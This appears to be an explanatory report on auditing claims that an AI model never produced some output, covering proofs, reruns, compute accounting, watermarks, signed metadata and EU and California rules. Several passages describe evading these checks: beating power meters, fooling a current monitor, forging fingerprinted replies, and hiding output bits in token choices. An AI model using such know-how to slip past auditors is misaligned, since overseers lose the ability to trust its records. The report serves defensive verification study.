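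*FlashProve-Next* can't prove that a model did not produce a particular reply, even if an auditor checks every token. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding differences can lead two honest runs with the same seed to choose different tokens, so more than one reply can be valid.

### Searching a log without opening it

A zero-knowledge proof could let outsiders, such as the publishers suing OpenAI, verify a search of every chat without reading any of them. The provider would publish the root of its log and the number of entries, *n*, and then prove this statement:

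There are *n* records that hash to the published root, and the matching rule finds no match in any of them.

The proof includes the hashing as equations, so the provider can't omit or alter a record. It then applies the matching rule to each record's text. Unlike an absence proof in a sorted tree, this method can detect short passages or close paraphrases. It can also prove a count, such as 24 matches. Because the proof doesn't reveal the text, the provider doesn't have to redact it first.

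The components for such a search exist, but not yet as a finished tool. *FlashProve-Next* specifies how to search for several strings at once inside a proof, but the current version does not accept user-supplied strings. Solberg's measurements allow a rough estimate of the resources such a search would need.

Proving Sable's equations for BLAKE3, a common hash function, takes 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte step. A 4-kilobyte answer needs about 68 steps, including those for its place in the tree, which take 0.19 milliseconds in total. Searching for an exact passage takes about one table lookup per character, and Sable handles nearly 2 billion lookups a second, so the search adds almost no time. The hashing figure leaves out other work, such as committing to the data. If the full proof takes three times as long, each answer takes about 0.6 milliseconds.

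If the matching rule is a classifier, the provider has to prove a run of the classifier on every answer. If Sable's proving time scales in proportion to model size, proving that a classifier with 100 million parameters read 1,000 tokens would take about 0.07 seconds. Sable's price works out at about $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Matching rule | 20 million answers | 40 billion answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | 3 GPU-hours, $8 | 6,700 GPU-hours, $17,000 |
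| Classifier, 100 million parameters | 390 GPU-hours, $1,000 | 780,000 GPU-hours, $2 million |
| Language model as judge, 8 billion parameters | 31,000 GPU-hours, $78,000 | 63 million GPU-hours, $160 million |

These estimates could be wrong by a factor of several, and adding zero knowledge to Sable would raise them. A chat with ten answers would cost ten times as much as a single answer. Still, a provable text search of everything ChatGPT has stored would probably cost far less than the "millions of dollars" OpenAI says it has spent on producing evidence. Images would cost much more. Just hashing a one-megabyte image would take about 0.14 seconds, over 200 times as long as a text answer, and running a classifier on it would take additional time.

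The provider has to commit to the log before the dispute begins, or it could remove damaging entries first. A proof also can't make up for deleted chats or a weak matching rule.

Searches can also invade privacy even if nobody reads the log. An opponent who could choose the rule could check whether any chat contained a certain person's name next to a diagnosis, and learn private facts one search at a time, so a court would need to approve each rule.

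### Runs that nobody proved

A proof of inference covers only the run it describes. If the developer runs the model again with a different seed, or for a different user, every earlier proof remains valid. *FlashProve-Next* describes its statement as being about possessing a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what". A developer can make such a record after the event, or for a request that no user sent.

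Requiring a proof with every reply would fail, as requiring a receipt would, because people who want illegal images will accept them without one. Proofs can improve a log by showing that the recorded outputs came from the committed model, so the provider can't replace a forbidden reply with an invented one. But Zhao's argument about the unlogged email still applies to any run the developer never proved.

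## Re-running requests and accounting for computing capacity

An auditor with access to a model's weights can check a logged reply without a cryptographic proof by running the request again with the same prompt and seed and comparing the results. This takes far less computing than a proof, but it too covers only recorded runs. To limit unrecorded runs, researchers working on international AI agreements have proposed accounting for computing capacity. If verified records account for nearly all the computing a data center's chips could have done, little capacity is left for hidden runs.

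### Why honest reruns differ

The floating-point rounding that complicates proofs of inference also complicates reruns, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

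A GPU usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. A rerun in a different batch can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, which changes the rest of the reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times under greedy decoding and gave 80 different replies.

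An auditor can avoid most of this divergence by feeding the logged reply back into the model and checking, at each position, which token the model would produce next given the logged text so far. One flipped token then doesn't affect the comparison at later positions. This check is also faster than regenerating the reply, because the model can process a whole text at once but has to generate it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted volunteers' computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

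### Telling noise from a different model

Researchers developed most of these checks to catch providers that advertise one model and run a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights.

The INTELLECT-2 project used a method called TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). Every 32 tokens, the provider packs the 128 largest activations (intermediate values) from the model's last layer into a 258-byte fingerprint. Rounding disturbs the largest activations least. The auditor recomputes the activations and rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, roughly their order of magnitude, or if the finer digits are too far apart. Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 exponents, while a secret instruction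 to praise tacos changed at least 67 and a different model changed at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests.

An earlier method, *SVIP* (2024), trains a small extra model to recognize the right activations. In Ong and colleagues' comparison, it missed 4.41% of substitutions and raised false alarms 3% of the time, which would mean 30 million false alarms a day at a billion replies a day.

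TOPLOC has a more serious weakness for someone checking a denial. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows that the model would have these activations when reading the text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could write a harmless reply by hand, run the real model over it and log a valid fingerprint. Nobody could detect the substitution unless the customer had received the original fingerprint.

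Their own method, Token-DiFR, uses the seed to check the choice of tokens. In the sampling procedure they study, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers, so the auditor can recompute the totals. Suppose the auditor gets 9.52 for "rain", 9.51 for "snow" and 6.20 for "sun". Rounding could explain the gap of 0.01 if the log has "snow", but not the gap of 3.32 if it has "sun", even though "sun" might be a sensible word there.

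With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits each after 300 tokens, and a wrong seed after 100 to 500. Some smaller changes took thousands of tokens. Because it needs this many tokens, the method verifies a batch of replies as a whole. That is enough to find a provider whose setup is consistently wrong, but a denial may concern one sentence. In one test, the software picked 1% of tokens at random from the top few instead of using the model's scores. For one of the Qwen models, the average gap failed to separate the mildest version of this fault from normal variation between correct runs, though a score that gave more weight to rare large gaps succeeded. A forged sentence should also produce large gaps, but the tests covered only faulty settings and software bugs.

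| Method | Extra data the provider keeps | Result in tests | Main weakness for checking a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVIP | 20 kilobytes per token | 3% false alarms, 4.41% misses | Needs a new detector for each model |
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes per token | No errors | Accepts a reply written by hand |
| Token-DiFR | The seed | Detects four-bit weights after 300 tokens | Tested on batches, not single sentences |
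| Activation-DiFR | 25–75% less than earlier fingerprints | Detects four-bit weights after 2 tokens | Accepts a reply written by hand |

(Activation-DiFR is a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, which compares compressed activations.)

A successor, *IMMACULATE* (2026), compares the model's scores instead of its activations. Its tests also involve cheaper substitutes, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in place of a 70-billion-parameter one.

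### Exact reruns

Other recent work tries to remove the noise altogether. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of it isn't random. Repeated runs on two common, unmodified inference programs matched to the last bit if the GPU model, weights, software versions, division of the model across GPUs and batch size were all the same. The exceptions were a few routines for weights stored as integers, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive. A provider would mainly need to start logging the batch size, one whole number per step.

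Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models on an ordinary processor, so an auditor doesn't need the provider's hardware. It works for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but doesn't yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use. When reruns are exact, the auditor doesn't have to set a tolerance, and a single differing bit means some part of the record is wrong.

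A provider could instead use software that gives the same result at any batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this and got 1,000 identical runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at about 61.5%, Cankaya puts it at about 20%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 model. Differences in results between GPU models are harder to remove. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 matching runs on two H100 machines but small differences between an H100 and an older A100. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of GPU for a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on different machines using whole numbers, but only if the batches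 are the same.

Exact reruns take little computing if the auditor picks records at random because, as with test requests, the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the log. By Cankaya's calculation, 3,200 reruns would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsified 0.1% of its records. For a service that handles two trillion tokens a day, these reruns would take about a hundred-thousandth of its computing. Random reruns would almost certainly miss one false record in a billion, but if a particular reply is in dispute, the auditor can rerun the corresponding request.

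A match proves that this model produces the logged reply when given the logged prompt and seed, but not that the customer sent that prompt. A provider could replace an entire exchange with a different one that the model really produced, and only a customer with a signed receipt could prove the replacement. The auditor also sees the weights and the users' chats, so a developer would probably insist that reruns take place in a secure facility.

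### Signs of an unlogged neighbor

Exact reruns can sometimes reveal an unlogged request. If a provider reports a batch of seven requests but actually ran eight, the original sums may have been done in a different order, and rerunning the seven may not reproduce the logged replies. In Cankaya's experiments, though, the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result. So an auditor could learn that the reported batch size was wrong, but not whether the extra request produced a recipe or an illegal image.

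The signal is also unreliable. Some neighboring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting the results when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Software that gives the same result at any batch size removes the signal. A provider can also run the forbidden request alone on another chip, where it does not change anyone else's reply.

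### The accounting argument

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organization RAND, describes how rival states could check each other's large-scale use of AI chips. Inspectors would have to verify that declared work is what the operator says it is, that the known data centers did nothing else, and that no hidden data centers exist. The approach resembles nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors account for nuclear material.

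For one data center, the argument comes down to a subtraction:

possible hidden work = total capacity − verified work

Take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each able to generate 1,000 tokens a second. In a day it could generate

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 = 864 billion tokens.

If the hardware could have produced at most 864 billion tokens and verified records account for 855 billion, at most 9 billion tokens could be hidden. The auditor doesn't need to know what a hidden run contained or where its record went, because a chip can't do two full loads of work at once. This avoids Zhao's objection that a log's omissions can't be detected from the log itself, since the total comes from the hardware.

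Both numbers are hard to establish. Capacity depends on the model, the length of the prompts and the software. An operator with faster software than it admits to can finish the declared work early and use the remaining time for hidden work. Chips also spend part of the day idle, which the auditor has to verify. A service that is busy by day and quiet at night might have logs for only 60% of its capacity. Unless other evidence shows that the chips were idle the rest of the time, hidden work could take up to 40% of capacity, or 346 billion tokens a day.

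### Counting chips and reading the meter

An inspector needs to know how many chips there are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes using purchase records and physical inspections, and moving chips into monitored facilities. Large sites are hard to hide, since a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips as a separate goal from checking that nobody uses them for large training runs. But these plans are designed to find big clusters. Baker and colleagues limit theirs to activities that use thousands of chips for months, so that it doesn't intrude on smaller ones. Someone could produce a single forbidden answer on one machine that none of these inventories would list.

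Cloud companies already keep records of which customers used which chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing these records and estimating each customer's computing as peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips. If the clouds shared their records, this would help find a customer that spreads a large job across several of them. The records are weaker evidence against the cloud company itself, because the company writes them.

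Power readings are harder to falsify, because the auditor can install the meter outside the machine. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that energy is a poor measure of work. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format but also on the data. An operator could declare a job, run it on data that needs less energy than the auditor has to allow for, and use the difference for hidden work.

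They carried out this attack and hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. Their theoretical upper limit was 116%, which can exceed 100% because the hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. With extra restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. The lower limit assumes, among other things, that the auditor can rerun the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, which no currently deployable method can provide. The figures are for single A100s, and the paper gives no limit for a whole data center. If the 5.9% limit held across the example cluster, it would leave room for about 51 billion hidden tokens a day.

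Sensors do better at recognizing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to one H200 GPU and recorded its normal pattern when idle and when answering requests. The monitor then detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, an operator could defeat it by secretly training while the inspector recorded the normal pattern. Mixing 18 five-second stretches of training into 340 of normal work stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

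If a developer falsely claimed that its model never produced certain outputs, the hidden work would be generating them. This would look like the declared work because both are generation, possibly by the same model. The experiment did not test this case.

### Watching the wires and filling the chips

A hidden answer is of little use until it leaves the data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that hashes all data entering and leaving a data center, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The operator keeps the data and the auditor keeps the hashes. Later the auditor picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show that the work it declared explains that data. Passive optical splitters let each side check what the other receives, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

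This comes close to the independent record that Zhao asks for. If the device covered every wire, and the operator had to produce all the data, a search could support the claim that no forbidden output left the building by wire in readable form. The operator would have to keep everything its users sent and received, which would raise the same privacy problems as in OpenAI's case. Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration.

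The device would not stop the model from generating a hidden output, and an operator might still get a short one out. An employee could carry it out on a memory stick, or the operator could hide it in ordinary replies. Suppose that, because of rounding, the auditor's rerun check has to accept either of two tokens at one position in 50. The operator can send one bit by choosing between them. A 500-token answer is about 2 kilobytes, or 16,000 bits, so hiding it would take 800,000 tokens of ordinary replies, which the example cluster generates in less than a tenth of a second. Exact reruns would prevent this because the operator would have no choice of token.

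An auditor can also keep idle chips busy. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes challenges that load a GPU's processing units and memory so heavily that the answers arrive on time only if the chip is working on them. An auditor could also test memory alone by filling it with random data. If the chip can return any part of that data immediately, its memory has no room left for a model's weights. But the operator controls the machines that run these challenges, and the challenges use electricity only to prove that a chip is doing nothing else.

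Data centers also train models, so the accounting has to include training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) extends exact reruns to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and reproduced all 2,100 tested steps bit for bit.

| Tool | State in late 2026 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Proposed for international agreements | Small or unlisted machines |
| Utilization records | Clouds keep them; outside audits are a proposal | Use that the operator leaves out |
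| Power and current sensors | Laboratory tests on single GPUs | Hidden generation that resembles declared work |
| Network monitoring | Design only | Outputs that stay inside or leave another way |
| Random recomputation | TOPLOC in real use; exact reruns in research | Runs that nobody recorded |
| Challenges that occupy a chip | Research tests | Work done between challenges |

Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the chip-based and sensor-based checks until research makes substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews closer to ready. Both may also help check claims that a model never produced something, since an engineer might know about an unlogged machine that no sensor covers.

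### One answer among 864 billion tokens

Even if all of this worked and the auditor could account for 99% of the example cluster's capacity, the remaining 1% could still produce about 8.6 billion tokens a day, or 17 million answers of 500 tokens each. If an image takes ten seconds on one chip, the same 1% could produce 864,000 images a day.

| Unexplained capacity | Hidden tokens per day | Hidden 500-token answers per day |
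|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86 billion | 173 million |
| 1% | 8.6 billion | 17 million |
| 0.01% | 86 million | 173,000 |
| 0.0001% | 864,000 | 1,728 |

Even the 1% bound would help rebut some accusations. If someone alleged that the cluster was secretly running a second chatbot for 100 million people, each getting ten 500-token answers a day, that service would need to generate 500 billion tokens a day, nearly 60 times the maximum consistent with the accounts. Accounting can therefore support a claim that no large-scale hidden generation took place, provided it covers every cluster with a copy of the model.

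Accounting for computing capacity can't exclude a single output. One 500-token answer takes half a second on one chip, and a cluster of 10,000 chips has 864 million chip-seconds in a day. To rule out that answer, the accounts would have to balance to within one part in 1.7 billion. The tightest limit that Kimpson and colleagues reached with a power meter, for one chip and with every restriction in place, was about one part in 17.

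## Testing whether a given text or image came from the model

Accounting for a data center's computing can't rule out that the model produced one short answer. In many disputes, though, the accuser already has the disputed text or image, so an auditor can test whether this model made it. The auditor can look for a watermark, read the file's signed metadata, search the provider's stored outputs for a copy, or compare the item statistically with what the model usually writes or draws.

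Testing whether a model produced a particular text or image is narrower than testing a claim about everything it has produced. Showing that one picture didn't come from the model doesn't establish what other pictures it made. It is also easier to show convincingly that an item came from the model than that it didn't, because an item can lose its identifying marks after it leaves the provider.

### Watermarks in text

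A provider can watermark an output by building in a pattern that people don't notice but a detector can find. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models with SynthID since 2024. Anthropic announced a version of the same method for Claude in August 2026 and explains the idea in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

Often, several words would work equally well as the next word in a text. After "The weather today was cold and", a model might write "overcast" or "grey", and normally the choice is random. With the watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. The result still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can work out which word the watermark favored at each such point and count how often the text uses that word.

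Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* illustrates this with eight free choices. The marked text agrees with the key at seven of them and the unmarked text at four, the number expected by chance. Eight choices are too few to rely on, since unmarked text would agree at seven or more about 3.5% of the time. With 80 choices, about one unmarked text in 600 billion would agree at 70 or more.

The watermark therefore works best on long passages where many of the words could have been different. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is right, so the key cannot affect the next word. Most computer code is similarly constrained.

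Copied articles are also hard to watermark. When a model repeats a memorized passage, it gives nearly all the probability to one word at each step, which leaves little room for a watermark. If the copy is exact, no test of the words alone could show whether they came from the model or the newspaper. A watermark would therefore be least useful for copied articles, which are the outputs that matter most in a dispute like the one between OpenAI and the publishers.

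### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a mark that the provider added, or report a mark on something the provider's model did not generate or edit. Anthropic's explanation gives no rate for either error. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to the marking rules in the EU's AI Act, requires companies that sign it to demonstrate "low error rates" but sets no figure. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there are no common benchmarks yet, so companies test their own systems by their own methods.

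In a simplified example, a passage has 20 free choices, and a detector reports a watermark if at least 16 of them agree with the key. Unmarked text reaches 16 by chance 0.6% of the time. If marked text agrees at seven-eighths of its choices on average, as in Every's illustration, the detector misses the watermark about 10% of the time.

Now suppose that someone replaces one word in ten. A new word also disturbs the choices that follow it, because the key takes the preceding words into account. If it uses three preceding words, a choice keeps its pattern only if four words in a row are unchanged, and the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The remaining choices are no better than coin tosses, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 60%. Longer passages hold up much better:

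| Words replaced | Miss rate, 20 free choices | Miss rate, 80 free choices | Miss rate, 320 free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 60% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 5 | 88% | 33% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 3 | 97% | 85% | 40% |

(Calculated for a detector with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. These are not measurements of any company's watermark.)

The pattern fits Anthropic's statement that light editing probably won't completely remove its mark but a full rewrite will. The United Nations University quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that the mark may not survive if someone has "heavily edited, paraphrased, translated" the text.

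An image has far more room for a mark than a paragraph does, because a program can make tiny changes to millions of pixels. But images also get rougher treatment. The EU code says a mark should withstand changes such as recompression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. It requires companies to measure their error rates after such changes but sets no passing score. Google and OpenAI both put SynthID watermarks in the images they generate, according to Android Authority, so a detector may also have to identify which company's mark it has found.

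### What a missing watermark is worth

Suppose a provider tests a disputed text, finds no watermark and announces that its model didn't write it. How much should that change anyone's mind? If the text was as likely as not to be the provider's before the test, and the detector has a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance afterwards is

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 9%

That is useful evidence, but if editing has raised the miss rate to 60%, the same calculation gives about 38%, so the test has barely changed the odds. The provider usually can't tell which miss rate applies, because it doesn't know what happened to the text before the accuser published it.

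The conclusion also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the model wrote the text. If other evidence, such as a recording of the user's screen, had already put that chance at 90%, a missing mark would lower it to 48% for unedited text and 85% for edited text.

The miss rate is 100% for texts that were never marked. Anthropic introduced its watermark with new models and planned to add it to older ones over several months, so the absence of a mark in a text supposedly written by Claude in 2025 is no evidence that Claude didn't write it. The same is true of very short texts, and of texts from a model with public weights if whoever runs it leaves out the marking step.

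Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence. With even odds before the test and the original error rates, text with a detected watermark has about a 99% chance of being the provider's. That figure depends on already having some reason to suspect the text. A university that ran the same detector on a million essays written entirely by people would get about 10,000 false alarms.

Even a correct detection may not settle the dispute. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press office could add an AI watermark to its own writing just by having Claude clean it up. Anthropic says proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to register, but concedes that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The watermark also doesn't identify the user or the chat, so an auditor can't use it to find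 the generation event in question.

### Signed metadata

Anthropic adds signed metadata, which is information stored alongside a file's contents, to images and some other files to record that Claude made or processed them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, the metadata follows C2PA, an open standard that Adobe, the BBC and several camera manufacturers have also adopted.

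A valid signature is better evidence than a watermark because it doesn't rely on probability. Unless someone has stolen or misused the signing key, the file came from a system that holds the key. But like a watermark, a signature may show only that the system processed the file. A genuine photograph that someone passed through an AI tool can carry the same kind of note as an image the tool generated.

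Missing metadata is very weak evidence that an image didn't come from the model. Signed metadata is separate from the picture itself, so a screenshot, which is a new file, doesn't include it. Suppose an image has a 50% chance of having come from a provider, and nine in ten copies of that provider's images lose their metadata while circulating online. Finding no metadata on the image lowers that chance only to 47%. Plain text has nowhere to store signed metadata.

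### Searching for a fingerprint

A provider that has kept its outputs can search them for the disputed item. A perceptual hash, also called a fingerprint, changes only slightly when an image changes slightly, so it can find slightly edited copies that an ordinary hash would miss.

One simple way to fingerprint an image is to shrink it to an eight-by-eight grid and write 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. A resized or recompressed copy will differ from the original in only a few of these 64 digits, so the provider looks for stored fingerprints that differ from the new image's in, say, ten digits or fewer.

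The right limit depends on the size of the archive. If the digits were random, two unrelated pictures would differ in ten digits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search through a billion stored fingerprints would turn up about ten false matches. A limit of five digits would give a false match in only about one search in 2,200, but it would miss more of the edited copies. False matches would be more common than this in practice, because real pictures are less varied than random digits (many have a bright sky at the top).

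Fingerprints help protect privacy because a provider can delete an image and keep only its 64-digit fingerprint. If software on a victim's own device computed the fingerprint, the victim could also avoid sending an illegal image to the company that may have made it. But a search that finds no match supports only a record claim.

### Attribution without a mark

The last test doesn't require anything to be done when the model generates the item. Commercial detectors such as Pangram look for habits of AI writing. Anthropic mentions two, the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly". Such habits may suggest that some AI wrote a text, but a company accused of generating the text needs to know whether its own model wrote it.

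An auditor with access to several models can try to answer that by comparing how likely each one would be to write the disputed text. If model A gives each token a probability 5% higher than model B does, on average, then over 200 tokens A is

1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000

times more likely than B to have produced the whole text. This looks decisive, but the auditor usually doesn't know the prompt. An instruction to write like a tabloid journalist can change the probabilities by much more than 5% a token, and may change them differently for the two models. The comparison also always has a winner, even if the real author is a person, or a third model that the auditor didn't include.

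For images, the equivalent test is to look for traces that a particular generator leaves. The EU code's term for all methods that don't rely on a mark added beforehand is "forensic detection". Its drafters judged that these methods were not mature enough in June 2026 to meet the legal requirements, and they let companies that offer them restrict the results to verified experts. A provider that denies making something because a forensic tool attributed it to another source would be relying on the weakest of these tests.

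### Forged marks and false blame

A provider can escape blame for an image when its mark is lost, but it can also be blamed wrongly. If somebody copies the mark onto an image that the provider's model never made, the detector will attribute the image to that model.

Ordinary false-alarm rates don't account for forged watermarks, because companies measure them on material without forged marks. Suppose again that the odds are even that the provider's model made an item, and that a detector finds 90% of real marks and raises false alarms on 1% of unmarked items. If nobody forges marks, a detection means a 99% chance that the model made the item. If 20% of the items falsely attributed to the provider carry a forged mark, that chance falls to about 81%. A provider accused because of its own watermark could then reasonably reply that the mark was forged, though a guilty provider would also make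 that claim.

Some people won't need to forge a watermark to pass off their own ideas as Claude's. Anthropic confirms that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. Somebody could write a vile pamphlet in French, have Claude translate it into English and claim that Claude wrote it. Claude did produce the English text, in the sense that it produces an article when a lawyer pastes one into the prompt, but anyone who took the watermark to mean that the ideas came from the model would be wrong.

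Cryptographers have proposed watermarks that are much harder to forge. In one design, the model writes a passage and the provider signs it. The model's word choices in the next passage then encode the signature, digit by digit. Anyone can read and check the signature, but only the provider could have made it.

The scheme is fragile. A common type of signature has 512 binary digits, so the text needs at least 512 free choices to carry it, and changing a single word in the signed passage makes the check fail. Error-correcting codes can protect the digits in the second passage, which carries the signature, but not the exact wording of the signed passage. The scheme would protect a provider well against false blame, but it would do less than an ordinary watermark to support a denial, because even a lightly edited copy of a real output would fail the check.

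It would also solve a problem with secret keys. When only the provider can run the detector, the accused company tests the evidence itself. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted in late November that most people could not test text for Claude's mark. Companies have a fair reason to restrict access to detectors and keys, since open access would help people remove or imitate the marks, but the restriction means that outsiders have to trust the company's answer.

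### The EU code of practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported that the grace period for systems already on the market ended on December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

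The code of practice, published on June 10, tells companies how they can comply. The European Commission emphasizes that signing is optional, and Garina adds that signing doesn't guarantee regulators will find a company compliant. By Anthropic's count, about 190 companies and organizations had signed by August.

For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, signatories must normally apply both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata is easy to read but also easy to lose, and the watermark should remain if that happens. Plain text needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens doesn't need one. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, puts 200 tokens at about 150 words. A forged quotation or a short set of dangerous instructions could easily be shorter than that.

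Each signatory must also offer a free way to check for its marks. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is expensive to run, but they may never charge regulators, police, journalists or independent researchers. Access to the text detector can be limited to such experts for now, because its results are less reliable. By February 2, 2027, companies must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a person with a suspicious picture won't have to try every provider's tool. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists the options, which include a shared detector and a public marker in the content that identifies the right tool.

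The most useful provision for settling disputes lets anyone who runs a check ask to download the result in a signed form, with a hash of the item, the identity of the detector and the time. If a provider tells a complainant in March that an image has no mark and tells a regulator in June that it does, the complainant can prove the contradiction. The signature doesn't prove that the answer was right. To check whether it was, regulators can ask for access to the marking and detection systems and run the disputed item through them without relying on the provider's public tool.

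The code's first draft would have required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields, but the final version makes both optional. Companies that choose to log must limit the log to outputs, give users control over it and delete it once it has served its purpose. The code also states that this provision creates no general commitment to log, monitor or retain prompts. A company can therefore comply fully with the code and still have no archive to search when a disputed image has lost its marks.

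### California's verification tool

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. The original act required companies with more than a million monthly users to offer a free "AI detection tool". Legislators postponed the act's start from January 2026. It became operative on August 2 according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), or August 1 according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office.

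That version lasted less than two months before an amending law, SB 1000, took effect on September 30 and replaced the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool", as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. SB 1000 also dropped the million-user threshold, so the duty now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. On the same day, the governor signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks, listed in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

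The new name is more accurate because the tool can verify only a disclosure, the hidden mark that the provider embedded. The tool still has to let people assess whether a provider's system created or altered an item, but a missing mark doesn't show that the item came from somewhere else. The tool has to stay free, accept an upload or a web address, and work without a visit to the provider's site. Companies may use a third party's tool and may limit access to prevent misuse. According to Morrison Foerster, the amended law has no counterpart to the EU code's signed, downloadable results.

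According to Morgan Lewis, large online platforms must detect embedded origin data and show it to users from January 1, 2027, and makers of cameras and recorders must offer similar marks from January 1, 2028. If platforms keep the marks instead of stripping them, fewer items will have lost their marks by the time they reach a detector, and a missing mark will be somewhat stronger evidence than it is now that an item did not come from the model.

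California requires the mark to give the provider's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. The EU code only encourages providers to include the company's name and the time. An investigator who finds a marked image could use the identifier to ask the provider for the matching log entry. If the mark is genuine and the log has no such entry, that proves the log is incomplete, which Zhao's auditor could never prove from the log alone.

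## Open weights: what the model could produce

Watermarks, signed metadata and logs all depend on the provider running the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on a computer the developer knows nothing about, so the developer can no longer support a claim that no copy of the model ever produced a particular text. But publishing the weights lets outsiders calculate how likely the model is to produce that text, which they usually can't do with a closed service.

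### Copies outside the developer's control

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, revoke access and update safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer loses these powers over downloaded copies. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), there is no central point from which to observe how people use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that nobody can roll them all back. The independent record that Zhao recommends doesn't exist for models on private laptops.

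People also modify their copies by fine-tuning them, compressing them or merging them with other models, and they can remove the safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A developer that denies its model made such an image therefore has to say whether modified copies count. The developer has no way of knowing whether a denial that includes them is true, but excluding them makes the denial narrower than most people would assume.

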